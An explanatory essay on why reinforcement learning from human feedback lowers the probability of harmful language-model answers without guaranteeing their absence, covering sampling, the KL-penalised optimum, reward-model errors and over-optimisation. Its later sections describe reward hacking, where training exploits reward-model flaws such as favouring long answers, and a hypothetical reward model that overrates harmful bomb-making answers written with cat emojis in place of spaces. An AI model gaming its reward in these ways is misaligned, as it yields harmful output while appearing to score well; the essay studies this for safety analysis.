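# Why reinforcement learning from human feedback makes AI behaviour likely rather than guaranteed, and what that means for safety

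## Language models, RLHF and what counts as a guarantee

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to give answers that people prefer. Developers show people pairs of answers and ask which is better, train a second model to predict those choices, and then adjust the language model until the second model gives its answers high scores. OpenAI trained InstructGPT this way in 2022, and later assistants built on its method.

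RLHF makes harmful or false answers rarer, but it provides no proof that they cannot occur. This matters most where a single bad answer could do serious damage.

### From tokens to answers

A language model works on tokens, which are short chunks of text such as a common word, part of a rare word or a comma. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as a fixed function from a context to a probability distribution over the next token. "Fixed" means that after training, the same context always yields the same probabilities.

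The software generates an answer one token at a time. It computes the probability distribution for the next token, draws one token at random from that distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text until it draws a special end-of-text token or reaches a length limit. The draw is the only random step, but two runs of the same question can produce very different answers because a different early draw changes the context for every later one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt make up the output distribution.

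Small chances of error add up over a long answer. Suppose that at each of 200 steps the model puts 99.99% of its probability on tokens that keep the answer acceptable, and that one bad token spoils the answer for good. About 2% of answers then go wrong. Nazeri's group also assume that a harmful beginning stays harmful whatever follows it.

Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probability distribution before each token is drawn. The last layer of the model produces a raw score z for each token, the software divides the scores by the temperature T, and each token receives a probability proportional to e^(z/T). At T = 1 these are the model's own probabilities. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% at T = 1, they have roughly 96.3%, 3.6% and 0.16% at T = 0.7. At T = 0.2 the third token's chance falls to about one in six billion, but it stays above zero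 at any temperature above zero.

Nazeri and colleagues sampled answers from one model to one prompt at two temperatures. They found no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0. The harm probability, meaning the chance that one sampled answer to a given prompt is harmful by a stated test, therefore depends on the settings as well as on the model. A developer who tests at one temperature and ships at another has not measured the harm probability of the shipped system.

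### The three steps of RLHF

Before RLHF, developers train the model on trillions of tokens of text, only to predict the next token. The resulting model does little except continue text. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". A raw Llama model completed it with George W. Bush, then drifted to the governor of Florida. A model with further training answered in a full sentence and added the dates of Bush's two terms.

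The first step of that further training is supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to sample prompts, and developers train the model to make those answers more probable. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert puts the number of examples at about 10,000 in the InstructGPT period. But good examples are slow to write, and qualities like tone or harmlessness have no single correct answer to copy. In a work with the same title, the statisticians Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

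The second step therefore starts from comparisons between answers. In an example from Lambert's talk, the prompt is to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. One answer explains that the Apollo program culminated in a successful lunar landing, while the other describes a special rocket and two astronauts who walked around and came home safely. Someone choosing for a six-year-old picks the second. Developers use many such choices (InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts) to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. The gap between two scores gives the predicted chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer. Under the usual formula, equal scores mean 50% and a gap of 2 means about 88%. The scores can reproduce any omissions or errors in the comparisons.

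In the third step, reinforcement learning, the language model generates answers to a further set of prompts, about 31,000 for InstructGPT. The reward model scores each complete answer, and a training algorithm adjusts the token probabilities to raise the average score, making high-scoring answers more likely. Because the language model can drift into text that exploits weaknesses of the reward model, developers subtract a KL penalty that grows as its output distribution moves away from that of a reference model, usually the model as it stood after the first step. The penalty is multiplied by a weight, β. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model but leaves it less room to raise its score.

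In these steps, the model learns to avoid giving addresses through example answers that leave them out and low scores on answers that happened to contain one during training. No one installs a rule such as "never output an address".

### Which variants laboratories use in 2026

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It trains the language model directly on the pairs of answers, raising the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. AI feedback has a language model pick the better answer, often using written principles, but otherwise follows RLHF. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* took this approach and needed far fewer human labels. Lambert puts the 2026 cost of a human comparison at a dollar or more and that of an AI comparison at less than a cent.

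The leading companies disclose only part of how they train their models. Google (2026) listed instruction data, reinforcement learning data and human-preference data in a summary of the training data for its Gemini models. Anthropic wrote in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that it pays crowd workers for preference selection, among other tasks. It also wrote that training after the next-token stage aims at the values in Claude's constitution, a document on how Claude should behave. The card's account of training does not name RLHF. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason before it answers, but does not specify what part human comparisons played.

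More is public about open models. Lambert describes a shift first to verifiable rewards, where a program checks a mathematical answer or runs tests on code, and then to training several specialist models and distilling them into one. Kimi K3 used nine specialists and DeepSeek V4 more than ten. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) reports that automated judges increasingly replace human preference labels in safety training. Lambert reports that frontier laboratories still treat human comparisons as a competitive advantage.

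RLHF in the strict sense is thus one of several methods used in training. This matters less for guarantees than one might expect, because every variant works by shifting the probabilities that a model assigns to tokens, and the trained model still assigns probabilities. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* describes the effect as making preferred responses more probable and dispreferred ones less probable. Flawed human judgment is less of a concern when the reward comes from running a test suite, but sampling and untested inputs remain concerns for every variant.

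### Three strengths of claim

A shop that runs a support assistant with access to its customer records might announce that "this assistant never reveals a customer's address". The shop could have very different grounds for that claim.

The strongest reading is a worst-case guarantee, a proof that a stated bad outcome cannot occur for any input within a stated set. Here, the guarantee might be that no address from the customer file appears in the answer, whatever message of up to 2,000 tokens a person types and whichever tokens the software draws. A single counterexample would refute it. The proof also needs a definition of "reveal". If the definition covers only exact matches with the file, the proof still holds when an answer reveals where a customer lives by describing the house as the yellow one opposite the station. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026), a proposal for building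 machine-checkable ethical rules into AI development, makes the general point that a formal guarantee holds relative to the chosen specification and model of the world.

A probabilistic guarantee is a weaker kind, a proven upper limit on how often the bad outcome occurs, with a stated confidence and a stated source of inputs. Suppose the shop draws 1,000 messages at random from its real traffic, runs each one once and finds no leaked address. The Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard method that Nazeri and colleagues apply to language models, turns a clean record of n samples into an upper limit of 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), where 1 − α is the confidence. At 99% confidence, the limit is about 0.53% for 1,000 samples and 0.053% for 10,000, and it never reaches zero. A shop with 10,000 conversations a day could meet the first limit and still leak about fifty addresses daily. The limit also applies only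 to the source of inputs sampled. Nazeri and colleagues sample a single fixed prompt repeatedly, so their limits cover only that prompt. The shop's limit covers traffic like the traffic it sampled, and stops applying when customers or thieves start to write differently.

A statistical tendency is a behaviour that testers have observed to be frequent or rare, with no proven limit outside the conditions they tested. If the shop's staff had made up the 1,000 messages themselves, the same clean record would show only a tendency. It would still be useful evidence, but the messages would not be a random sample of what customers type, so nobody could calculate from them how the model would behave with real customers. RLHF on its own supports only claims of this kind. A probabilistic guarantee also requires a sampling plan and a calculation, and a worst-case guarantee requires a proof.

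### Two meanings of "probabilistic"

A model trained with RLHF is "probabilistic" in two senses. First, the software samples its outputs at random, so the same prompt can produce a good answer one time and a bad one the next. Second, nobody has proved how the model behaves on untested inputs. This second uncertainty is a gap in people's knowledge and would remain even if the model contained no randomness.

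If the software always picks the most likely token instead of drawing one at random, a setting known as greedy decoding, each prompt has exactly one answer, apart from small numerical differences between machines. This is because the model is a fixed function and the draw was the only random step. The probability of harm for any given prompt is then either 0 or 1. This is an improvement for prompts that rarely leaked an address, but if the most likely tokens spell out the address, the model now leaks it every time.

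Nobody knows which prompts are of which sort. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible prompts of only 20 tokens, and testers will never try more than a tiny fraction of them. The shop's assistant might always refuse to answer "What is Maria Keller's address?" but always answer someone who claims to be a courier and asks which street parcel 1182 was for. Testers could run the first prompt another thousand times without learning how the assistant responds to the second.

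Randomness does not rule out a guarantee either. A standard die is random but never shows a seven. Similarly, if the software removed certain tokens from the list before each draw, those tokens would never appear, at any temperature. Random sampling is therefore a smaller obstacle than the lack of any proof about what the trained model does across all the inputs it may receive.

### The standard view

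Researchers writing in 2026 agree that RLHF does not guarantee safe behaviour, but they emphasise different reasons. Nazeri and colleagues write that alignment methods such as RLHF significantly reduce undesired outputs but "cannot eliminate risk nor provide guarantees about the absence of harmful behavior". They emphasise sampling, in which the probability of a harmful answer may be extremely small but is rarely exactly zero. In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) call the guarantees from such training "fundamentally statistical rather than formal", partly because training data sparsely sample a practically unlimited space of interactions, leaving many inputs untested. Drechsler and Plump distinguish a statistical objective, which can strongly discourage a behaviour but still leave it possible, from a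 formal invariant, a condition that the modelled system must never reach. OpenAI acknowledged the limits of testing when it amended GPT-6 Astra's system card a few days after release, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

However, a non-zero probability of harm is a weak objection by itself. A service that gives a billion answers a day, each with a one in ten million chance of harm, produces about a hundred harmful answers daily. If the chance were one in 10^30, the service would almost certainly produce none in billions of years, and the lack of a proof would not matter. Developers cannot tell from RLHF which of these two services they have built.

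## How the training objective lowers a probability without reaching zero

The third step of RLHF balances the average reward against the KL penalty. This trade-off has an exact solution, which shows how rare a harmful answer would become if the training worked perfectly.

### The objective and its optimum

Take a single prompt. Let q₀(y) be the probability of an answer y in the reference model, q(y) its probability in the model under training, and r(y) its reward. Training adjusts q to make this quantity as large as possible:

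(average of r(y)) − β × KL(q, q₀)

The KL divergence, KL(q, q₀), is the average of log(q(y)/q₀(y)). Both averages are over answers drawn from q. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO, derives the best q with the help of a third distribution:

q*(y) = q₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of q₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging the definition gives r(y) = β log(q*(y)/q₀(y)) + β log Z. Putting this in place of r(y) in the objective cancels q₀ and leaves

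β log Z − β × KL(q, q*)

Training cannot change Z, which depends only on the reference model and the reward. The objective is therefore largest when KL(q, q*) is zero, which happens only when q equals q*.

The optimal policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Since e^(r/β) is positive for any finite reward r, every answer with a nonzero probability in the reference model still has a nonzero probability in the optimal policy, however low its reward.

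Suppose the reference model answers a certain question harmfully 1% of the time, and every harmful answer has a reward 10β below that of every acceptable one. Training to the optimum multiplies the odds of harm, initially 1 to 99, by e^(−10), or about 1/22,000. The probability of a harmful answer falls from 1% to about 4.6 in 10 million. If the question were asked a billion times, the reference model would give about 10 million harmful answers and the ideal trained model about 460.

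The harm probability at the optimum is very sensitive to β. If developers halve β without changing the rewards, the same reward gap is 20 times the new β, and the probability drops to about 2 in 100 billion.

The objective is also nearly flat around its optimum. In the original example, a model whose training stops at a harm probability of 1 in 100,000 has achieved 99.98% of the possible improvement, but it would still give 10,000 harmful answers in a billion queries. Moving from the optimum to exactly zero would lower the objective by less than a millionth of β. A developer watching the training score could not tell apart the model that stopped early, the model at the optimum and the model at zero.

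### The same formula as Bayesian updating

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that the optimum has the form of Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by how well it fits the evidence, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Here the reference model is the prior, e^(r/β) is the measure of fit, and the optimum is the updated distribution, or posterior. Training approximates that posterior, a procedure statisticians call variational inference.

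In one of their examples, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, the optimum is the reference model's distribution conditional on the text being inoffensive. A text with a 99.9% chance of being offensive becomes less likely but is not ruled out, because it keeps a thousandth of its original weight before rescaling.

Ruling out a behaviour entirely requires an all-or-nothing rule. Korbak and colleagues consider a dialogue system that must never curse. Its designers could multiply the reference probability of each text by 0 if it contains a curse and by 1 if it does not. Cursing then has a probability of exactly zero in the target distribution, and all other texts keep their relative probabilities.

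But the trained network still has to match that target, and it may be unable to represent it. Software that discards every answer containing a curse and draws again can sample from the target directly, if it detects every curse. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between choosing the wrong target and approximating the right one badly. Ordinary RLHF's target already gives curses a non-zero probability, and the trained network only approximates that target.

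### Training without the penalty

Some developers drop the KL penalty. The ideal solution then puts all probability on the answer with the highest reward, or splits it among answers that tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and note that, in practice, it shows up as repetitive and less fluent text. At the ideal solution, a harmful answer with a lower reward would have a probability of exactly zero, but training only approaches that solution without reaching it.

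A model with two possible outputs, one acceptable and one harmful, shows why training lowers a probability without reaching zero. Let p be the probability of the harmful output and "gap" the difference in reward between the two outputs. Each output has a raw score, and the difference between the two scores determines p. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives the exact gradient. Training changes each raw score at a rate equal to the output's probability times its reward minus the average reward, with the subtraction done first.

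1. The harmful output's reward lies (1 − p) × gap below the average, so its raw score falls at the rate p(1 − p) × gap.
2. The acceptable output's reward lies p × gap above the average, so its raw score rises at the same rate.
3. The difference between the scores therefore widens at the rate 2p(1 − p) × gap.
4. Each small increase in that difference lowers p by p(1 − p) times as much, so p falls at the rate 2 × gap × p²(1 − p)².

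When p is small, (1 − p)² is close to 1, so 1/p grows at a steady rate of 2 × gap. After a long enough training time t, measured as the number of steps times the step size, p is roughly 1/(2 × gap × t).

Each tenfold cut therefore takes about ten times as much training. With a gap of 1 and a starting probability of 1%, the harmful output's probability falls to 0.1% after about 450 units of time, 0.01% after 5,000, 0.001% after 50,000 and 0.0001% after 500,000. The decline slows because the push against the harmful output shrinks as that output becomes less likely.

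Mei and colleagues proved that the same pattern holds for any finite number of outputs. The shortfall in average reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of training steps, and with limited step sizes it cannot shrink faster. They also analysed training with an entropy bonus, which is equivalent to a KL penalty towards a reference model that gives every output the same probability. The model then approaches its optimum exponentially fast, but that optimum gives every output a probability above zero. The rate in their proof is proportional to the smallest probability any output has during training, so an optimum that gives some output a very low probability can still take very long to reach.

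### Outputs that training never samples

Those results assume exact gradients, which take every possible output into account. Real training estimates the gradient from sampled answers. If a harmful answer has a probability of one in ten million, a run that samples a million answers has about a 10% chance of producing it at least once. If it never appears, the reward model never scores it, so training can change its probability only indirectly, by changing the probabilities of other answers.

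*Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report by the chip company NVIDIA on long training runs, describes a typical set-up. The software samples 16 answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group average. It skips prompts on which all 16 answers succeed or all fail, because the model can't learn from them. A harmful answer with a probability of 0.1% would appear in only about 1.6% of such groups. In RLHF, the reward model gives graded scores, so a group of 16 acceptable answers still leads to an update, but it only favours some acceptable answers over others.

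Studies of rewarded behaviour show the same dependence on sampling. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports that a model learns a new action only after that action has succeeded in enough sampled groups. The required number could be calculated in advance and held across learning rates, training algorithms and model sizes.

A language model uses the same parameters to produce every answer, rather than storing a separate score for each, so correcting one answer also changes others. If training lowers the probability of an answer that gives a customer's address, it probably also lowers the probability of similar answers that training never sampled. Otherwise RLHF would hardly work, since almost every answer a chatbot gives is new.

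*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) offers some support. The researchers trained a small model to solve puzzles by rewriting strings of symbols under known rules, so that they could check every step. Their analysis shows that group-based training strengthens any feature more common in a group's successes than in its failures, and weakens any feature more common in the failures. Invalid shortcuts stayed rare under this training, but accumulated when the researchers instead trained the model only to imitate its own successful answers, some of which contained invalid steps.

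This evidence concerns reasoning errors and doesn't show how far a correction spreads. Training a model to refuse direct requests for an address may do little to stop it from answering a courier who asks which street a parcel was for. The same mechanism can also make harmful answers more detailed and confident if raters prefer those qualities in most comparisons.

### What "not zero" leaves out

The softmax function, which converts a model's raw scores into token probabilities, never produces an exact zero. Every finite answer that the software permits therefore has a positive probability, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash*. This is true both before and after RLHF, even for gibberish. If a model chooses evenly among 100,000 tokens at each step, a particular 100-token string has a probability of 10^(−500). A non-zero probability of harm is therefore not a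 defect specific to RLHF, and only the size of that probability matters.

The formula for the optimum does not predict how far training lowers a probability, because real training stops far short of the optimum. NVIDIA set β to 0.0001 and gave a mathematical answer a reward of 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was not. The gap between the two rewards is therefore 10,000β, and the optimum would multiply the odds of a wrong answer by about 10^(−4,343). At that optimum, the model would almost certainly solve any problem that the reference model solves once in several thousand attempts. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, Wu's group found that the original model could solve 93.3% of the problems at least once in 8,192 attempts, but NVIDIA's trained model was right in only 45.6% of single attempts. Part of this shortfall comes from applying the training to new problems, since NVIDIA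 used the contest for validation.

NVIDIA found that the KL penalty came to dominate as training went on, making updates ever smaller, so its engineers periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the trained one. Each reset allows the odds of harm to shrink again. In the earlier example, a second full round with the same gap would lower the probability of harm from 4.6 in 10 million to about 2 in 100 billion. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance from the reference.

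Exact zeros do occur, mostly because of how the software picks tokens. Many systems use truncated decoding, which sets the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero before each draw and rescales the rest. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold p, such as 0.95. If three candidates have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, that threshold removes the third, and every answer that needs it at that point becomes impossible. Rounding can also produce zeros, since ordinary 32-bit arithmetic cannot represent positive numbers much smaller than 10^(−45).

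Truncation makes a model safer on prompts where a harmful answer requires a very unlikely token. But the dropped tokens change with the context. A token with a probability of 1% after one wording of a question may have 6% after another, and a threshold of 0.95 never removes a token with more than 5%. A worst-case guarantee would need a proof that, for every prompt in the stated set, each harmful answer contains at least one dropped token. The guarantee would also hold only for those decoding settings, which anyone running a downloaded model can change.

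### Does reinforcement learning only reweight existing abilities?

The formula for the optimum only reweights outputs the reference model could already produce. Researchers have disputed since 2025 whether real training does more. If training only reweights, abilities that developers want to suppress probably remain in the trained model but are less likely to appear. If it can make extremely rare behaviour common, tests of the reference model are a poor guide to what the trained model will do.

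Nearly all the evidence comes from training with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer. Researchers compare models by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves problems, and pass@k for a large k measures how many it can solve at all.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each (pass@1), but the original models overtook them once the number of attempts reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, an original 32-billion-parameter model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at pass@128. In one of the group's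 own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

To rule out lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the original model's reasoning on the 25 hardest school-level problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They also checked, for only two problems, how likely the original model was to produce the trained model's solutions, and found that they were among the answers it already tended to give. Training on a stronger model's worked solutions did raise the whole pass@k curve, which suggests that the limit came from the reinforcement learning rather than the small model.

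Wu's group checked 3,404 questions individually, with up to 16,384 attempts per question in some tests. The second version of NVIDIA's long-trained model solved 48 questions that the original never solved, but failed on 175 that the original had solved. Losses outnumbered gains for all eight trained models in the comparison. Still, the trained models were often much more reliable. On a hard graph-colouring task, the first version of NVIDIA's model answered 96% of questions correctly at the first attempt, against 12% for the original, although both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts.

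Wu and colleagues prove that ideal reweighting with a right-or-wrong reward can never lower pass@k, because it raises the total probability of correct answers to every question. Real training must therefore do something else as well to cause these losses, such as improving answers to some questions while worsening answers to others. A KL penalty does not reliably prevent these losses. When Yue's group added one with a weight of 0.001, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 was much lower.

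The main reply is that earlier runs were too short or used the wrong problems. NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU hours on 136,000 problems in five areas. Pass@1 rose by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. These gains alone do not show that training extended what the model could solve, since reweighting also raises pass@1. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, reports that in the related ProRL study, long training kept extending what the model could solve on some difficult programming and unfamiliar tasks, but levelled off on others.

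The clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can produce new abilities is the string-rewriting experiment by Abdulsalam and colleagues. Before this training, the model solved 17.5% of 80 test problems and none of the 32 hardest, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. Afterward, it could solve the hardest problems within 16 attempts. The step-by-step record shows that the model first became better at single moves, then learned to merge several moves into one valid shortcut absent from its earlier training data. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained language model, in a task on simplifying logic circuits.

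Large-k averages can also hide gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a model could not solve in 256 attempts before training. A fair number became solvable, but a larger number of other problems became unsolvable, so the overall score did not show the gains. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports that training on hard problems extends a model's abilities the most, but that long training on them can leave it unable to solve easier ones it could solve before.

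Results from autumn 2026 mostly favour reweighting over new abilities for models in use. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the models they started from, which had already learned to reason at length. Most of the gains came from finishing within the token limit or from being right more often on problems that the earlier model could already solve. Problems that the earlier model had failed in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points on any test set. A model can fail eight times on a problem it is able to solve, so this figure probably overstates the gain from new abilities. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, 3.5% still counted as newly solved after Yang resampled or read the answers.

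Studies of the models' internals have produced conflicting results. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tracked a one-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of training. Its first-try accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, but its internal signals of a reasoning mistake did not become clearer. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were near zero early in training and clearly active by the end.

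*Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues that the outcome depends on the starting model, so the general question has no single answer. In its experiments, reinforcement learning helped only when the model already produced a complete solution occasionally. Mastering the separate steps was not enough, but examples of how to combine them led to occasional successes that training could build on. This fits most of the findings above. The models Yang studied already reasoned well, so there was little left to discover, while the string-rewriting model could already make the basic moves and still had many ways of combining them to learn.

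None of these experiments measured harmful answers, and they rewarded correct behaviour, whereas RLHF lowers unwanted behaviour. If the pattern carries over, RLHF mostly makes harmful abilities rarer, and later training could make them common again. Even the abilities that Wu's group counted as lost may still be there. Zero successes in 8,192 independent attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to 0.037%. If the success were a harmful answer, that rate would mean up to about 366,000 cases in a billion queries.

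## What follows from a reward learned from limited human judgments

The calculations so far assumed that harmful answers receive lower rewards than acceptable ones. In RLHF, the rewards come from a model that developers fit to a limited number of human choices, and that model can badly misjudge some answers. If it scores the harmful answers in the earlier example 10β above the acceptable ones instead of 10β below, training to the optimum raises the probability of harm from 1% to 99.6%.

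### From comparisons to a reward

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

A gap of 2 gives 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or about 88%. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. Each comparison adds a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the answer the person chose. With a gap of 2, the loss is 0.13 if the person chose the higher-scoring answer and 2.13 if they chose the other.

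Liu, Shi and Sun point out that comparisons determine only the differences between rewards. Adding 5 to every score, for example, changes no prediction. If raters see two dangerous answers to the same question, their choice shows which one they dislike less, but not that both are unacceptable. The formula also turns disagreement into a single number. An 88-to-12 split produces a reward gap of 2 whether the 12 misread the question or noticed a danger the 88 missed.

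### Accurate on average, wrong on the rare cases

If 100 of 100,000 training comparisons concern dangerous requests, a reward model that picks the wrong answer in all 100 and the right one everywhere else is still 99.9% accurate. These errors also barely raise the training loss. If the model scores the wrong answer 2 points higher each time, they add about 0.002 to the average loss, which would be 0.69 if the model were guessing on every comparison.

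Noise in the choices makes such a region even harder to detect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, simulated noisy raters by treating a large reward model's scores as the truth and drawing each choice at random from the Bradley–Terry formula. In 33.6% of 300,000 comparisons, the simulated rater chose the lower-scoring answer. A reward model that reproduced the true scores exactly would therefore have matched only about 66% of the choices, and nobody would notice if that figure fell by a tenth of a percentage point.

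*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which optimisation makes a rare error common. A model gives each of two answers 49% of the time and a third 2% of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 respectively, but the third has a superficial feature that earns it the highest reward. The reward ranks the two common answers correctly, so it is right in about 92% of comparisons between different answers drawn from this model. Strong optimisation nevertheless moves probability to the third and worst answer.

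A reward model's benchmark accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to how well a language model trained on it will perform. In one group of nine reward models in *RewardBench 2* (2025), benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, yet the language models trained on them with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The highest-scoring language model was trained on the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score. *Reward Auditor* (2025), which tests reward models on realistically altered inputs, also reports that they are generally fragile on safety questions, with high risks for nearly all the models.

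### Why low error does not limit the damage

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) ask when a low average error in the reward model guarantees a good final model. They measure the final model by its regret, the shortfall in true reward on a scale from 0 for the best possible behaviour to 1 for the worst. For an error limit ε and a regret limit L, they call a source of training data safe if every reward model with an average error of at most ε on that data leads to an optimised model with regret below L. One counterexample therefore makes the source unsafe, even if training is unlikely to produce that reward model.

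Fluri's group first show that if the data source gives every possible pair of prompt and answer some positive probability, a small enough ε makes it safe. But that ε must be smaller than L/√2 times the probability of the rarest pair, and the other factors in their formula can only lower it. Among the 10^100 possible answers of 20 tokens, the rarest has a probability of at most 10^(−100). For a regret limit of 0.1, ε would have to be below about 10^(−101). No test could confirm an error that small. The group also show that their bound is tight to within a factor of √2.

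It is more realistic to assume that developers fix ε in advance. The data are then unsafe if some bad way of behaving uses only pairs that together make up less than ε of the data. The proof constructs a reward model that is correct everywhere except on those pairs, where it gives a very high reward. Its average error stays below ε, but an AI that maximises its reward behaves badly. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that refuses to explain bomb-making in ordinary text but was trained with a reward model that overrates harmful answers in which a cat emoji replaces every space.

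Collecting more examples of that style does not solve the problem if there are many other harmful styles. Suppose ε is 0.1% and there are 1,000 harmful styles with no answers in common. Their shares of the data cannot total more than 100%, so at least one style has a share of 0.1% or less, which makes every possible data source unsafe. Languages, codes and formats offer far more than 1,000 styles, which is why Fluri's group consider worst-case guarantees of this kind impossible in many realistic settings.

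### What the KL penalty changes

Fluri and colleagues prove that if training penalises moving away from the reference model and the data again cover every pair, a small enough error guarantees less regret than the reference model had. Training then cannot make the model worse overall, but the required error is again likely to be too small to achieve.

Their theorem for RLHF assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, the KL penalty and comparisons between answers drawn from the reference model. Under these assumptions, the data are unsafe if every prompt has at least one bad answer that the reference model gives with sufficiently low probability.

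The formula for the KL-penalised optimum shows why. Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of one in a trillion in the reference model. If its reward is mistakenly 28β higher than that of every other answer, its probability rises to about 59%, and at 35β it rises to 99.9%. An answer a thousand times rarer needs only another 7β. Raters would see the original answer about once in 500 billion comparisons, and the rarer one a thousand times less often. As an answer becomes rarer, the chance of catching the mistake falls in proportion to its probability, but the penalty grows only logarithmically.

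### Where the theorem may be too pessimistic

Fluri and colleagues treat the training methods as black boxes and ask only whether a bad reward model exists. They acknowledge that deep learning often does better than its worst case, call their results "weak evidence" that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use, and leave open how many real failures have this cause. A reward model uses the same parameters to score all answers, so training probably seldom produces one that misjudges emoji-spaced text but scores every similar text correctly.

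The theorem also assumes that training finds the optimum. Real training learns only from the answers it samples, and it would almost certainly never sample a one-in-a-trillion answer that the reward model overrates. It can reach such an answer only by first reinforcing more likely ones that the reward model also overrates. It takes experiments to find out whether this happens in practice.

### Over-optimisation

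Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, provided the classic measurements of over-optimisation, in which a learned reward keeps rising while the true reward it approximates falls. Because human labels are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. When they optimised a language model against one of these smaller reward models, the smaller model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell.

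For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed d × (a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model and a and b are fitted constants. The gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and, if the formula continues to hold, falls to zero at 2.7 times that distance. Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed or reduced the decline, but fewer than about 2,000 comparisons gave results little better than chance. A KL penalty made the run stop earlier on the same curve but did not improve the gold score at any given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

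Later work found the same pattern without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted Gao's formula to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Models often gain undeserved reward by writing long answers, but penalising length did not remove the decline. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes over-optimisation as consistent across training methods and model sizes. But a flawed reward does not always cause a decline. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), it depends on whether the errors favour the behaviour that optimisation selects.

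More data helps slowly. In a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, Aouad and colleagues prove that the gain in true reward is at most

s × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence from the reference model, s is the standard deviation of the true rewards, and p is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. With p = 1 and no limit on K, 1,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations, and a million allow 5.4. The formula also suggests that once K exceeds roughly log(pM), moving further from the reference model adds risk and no benefit.

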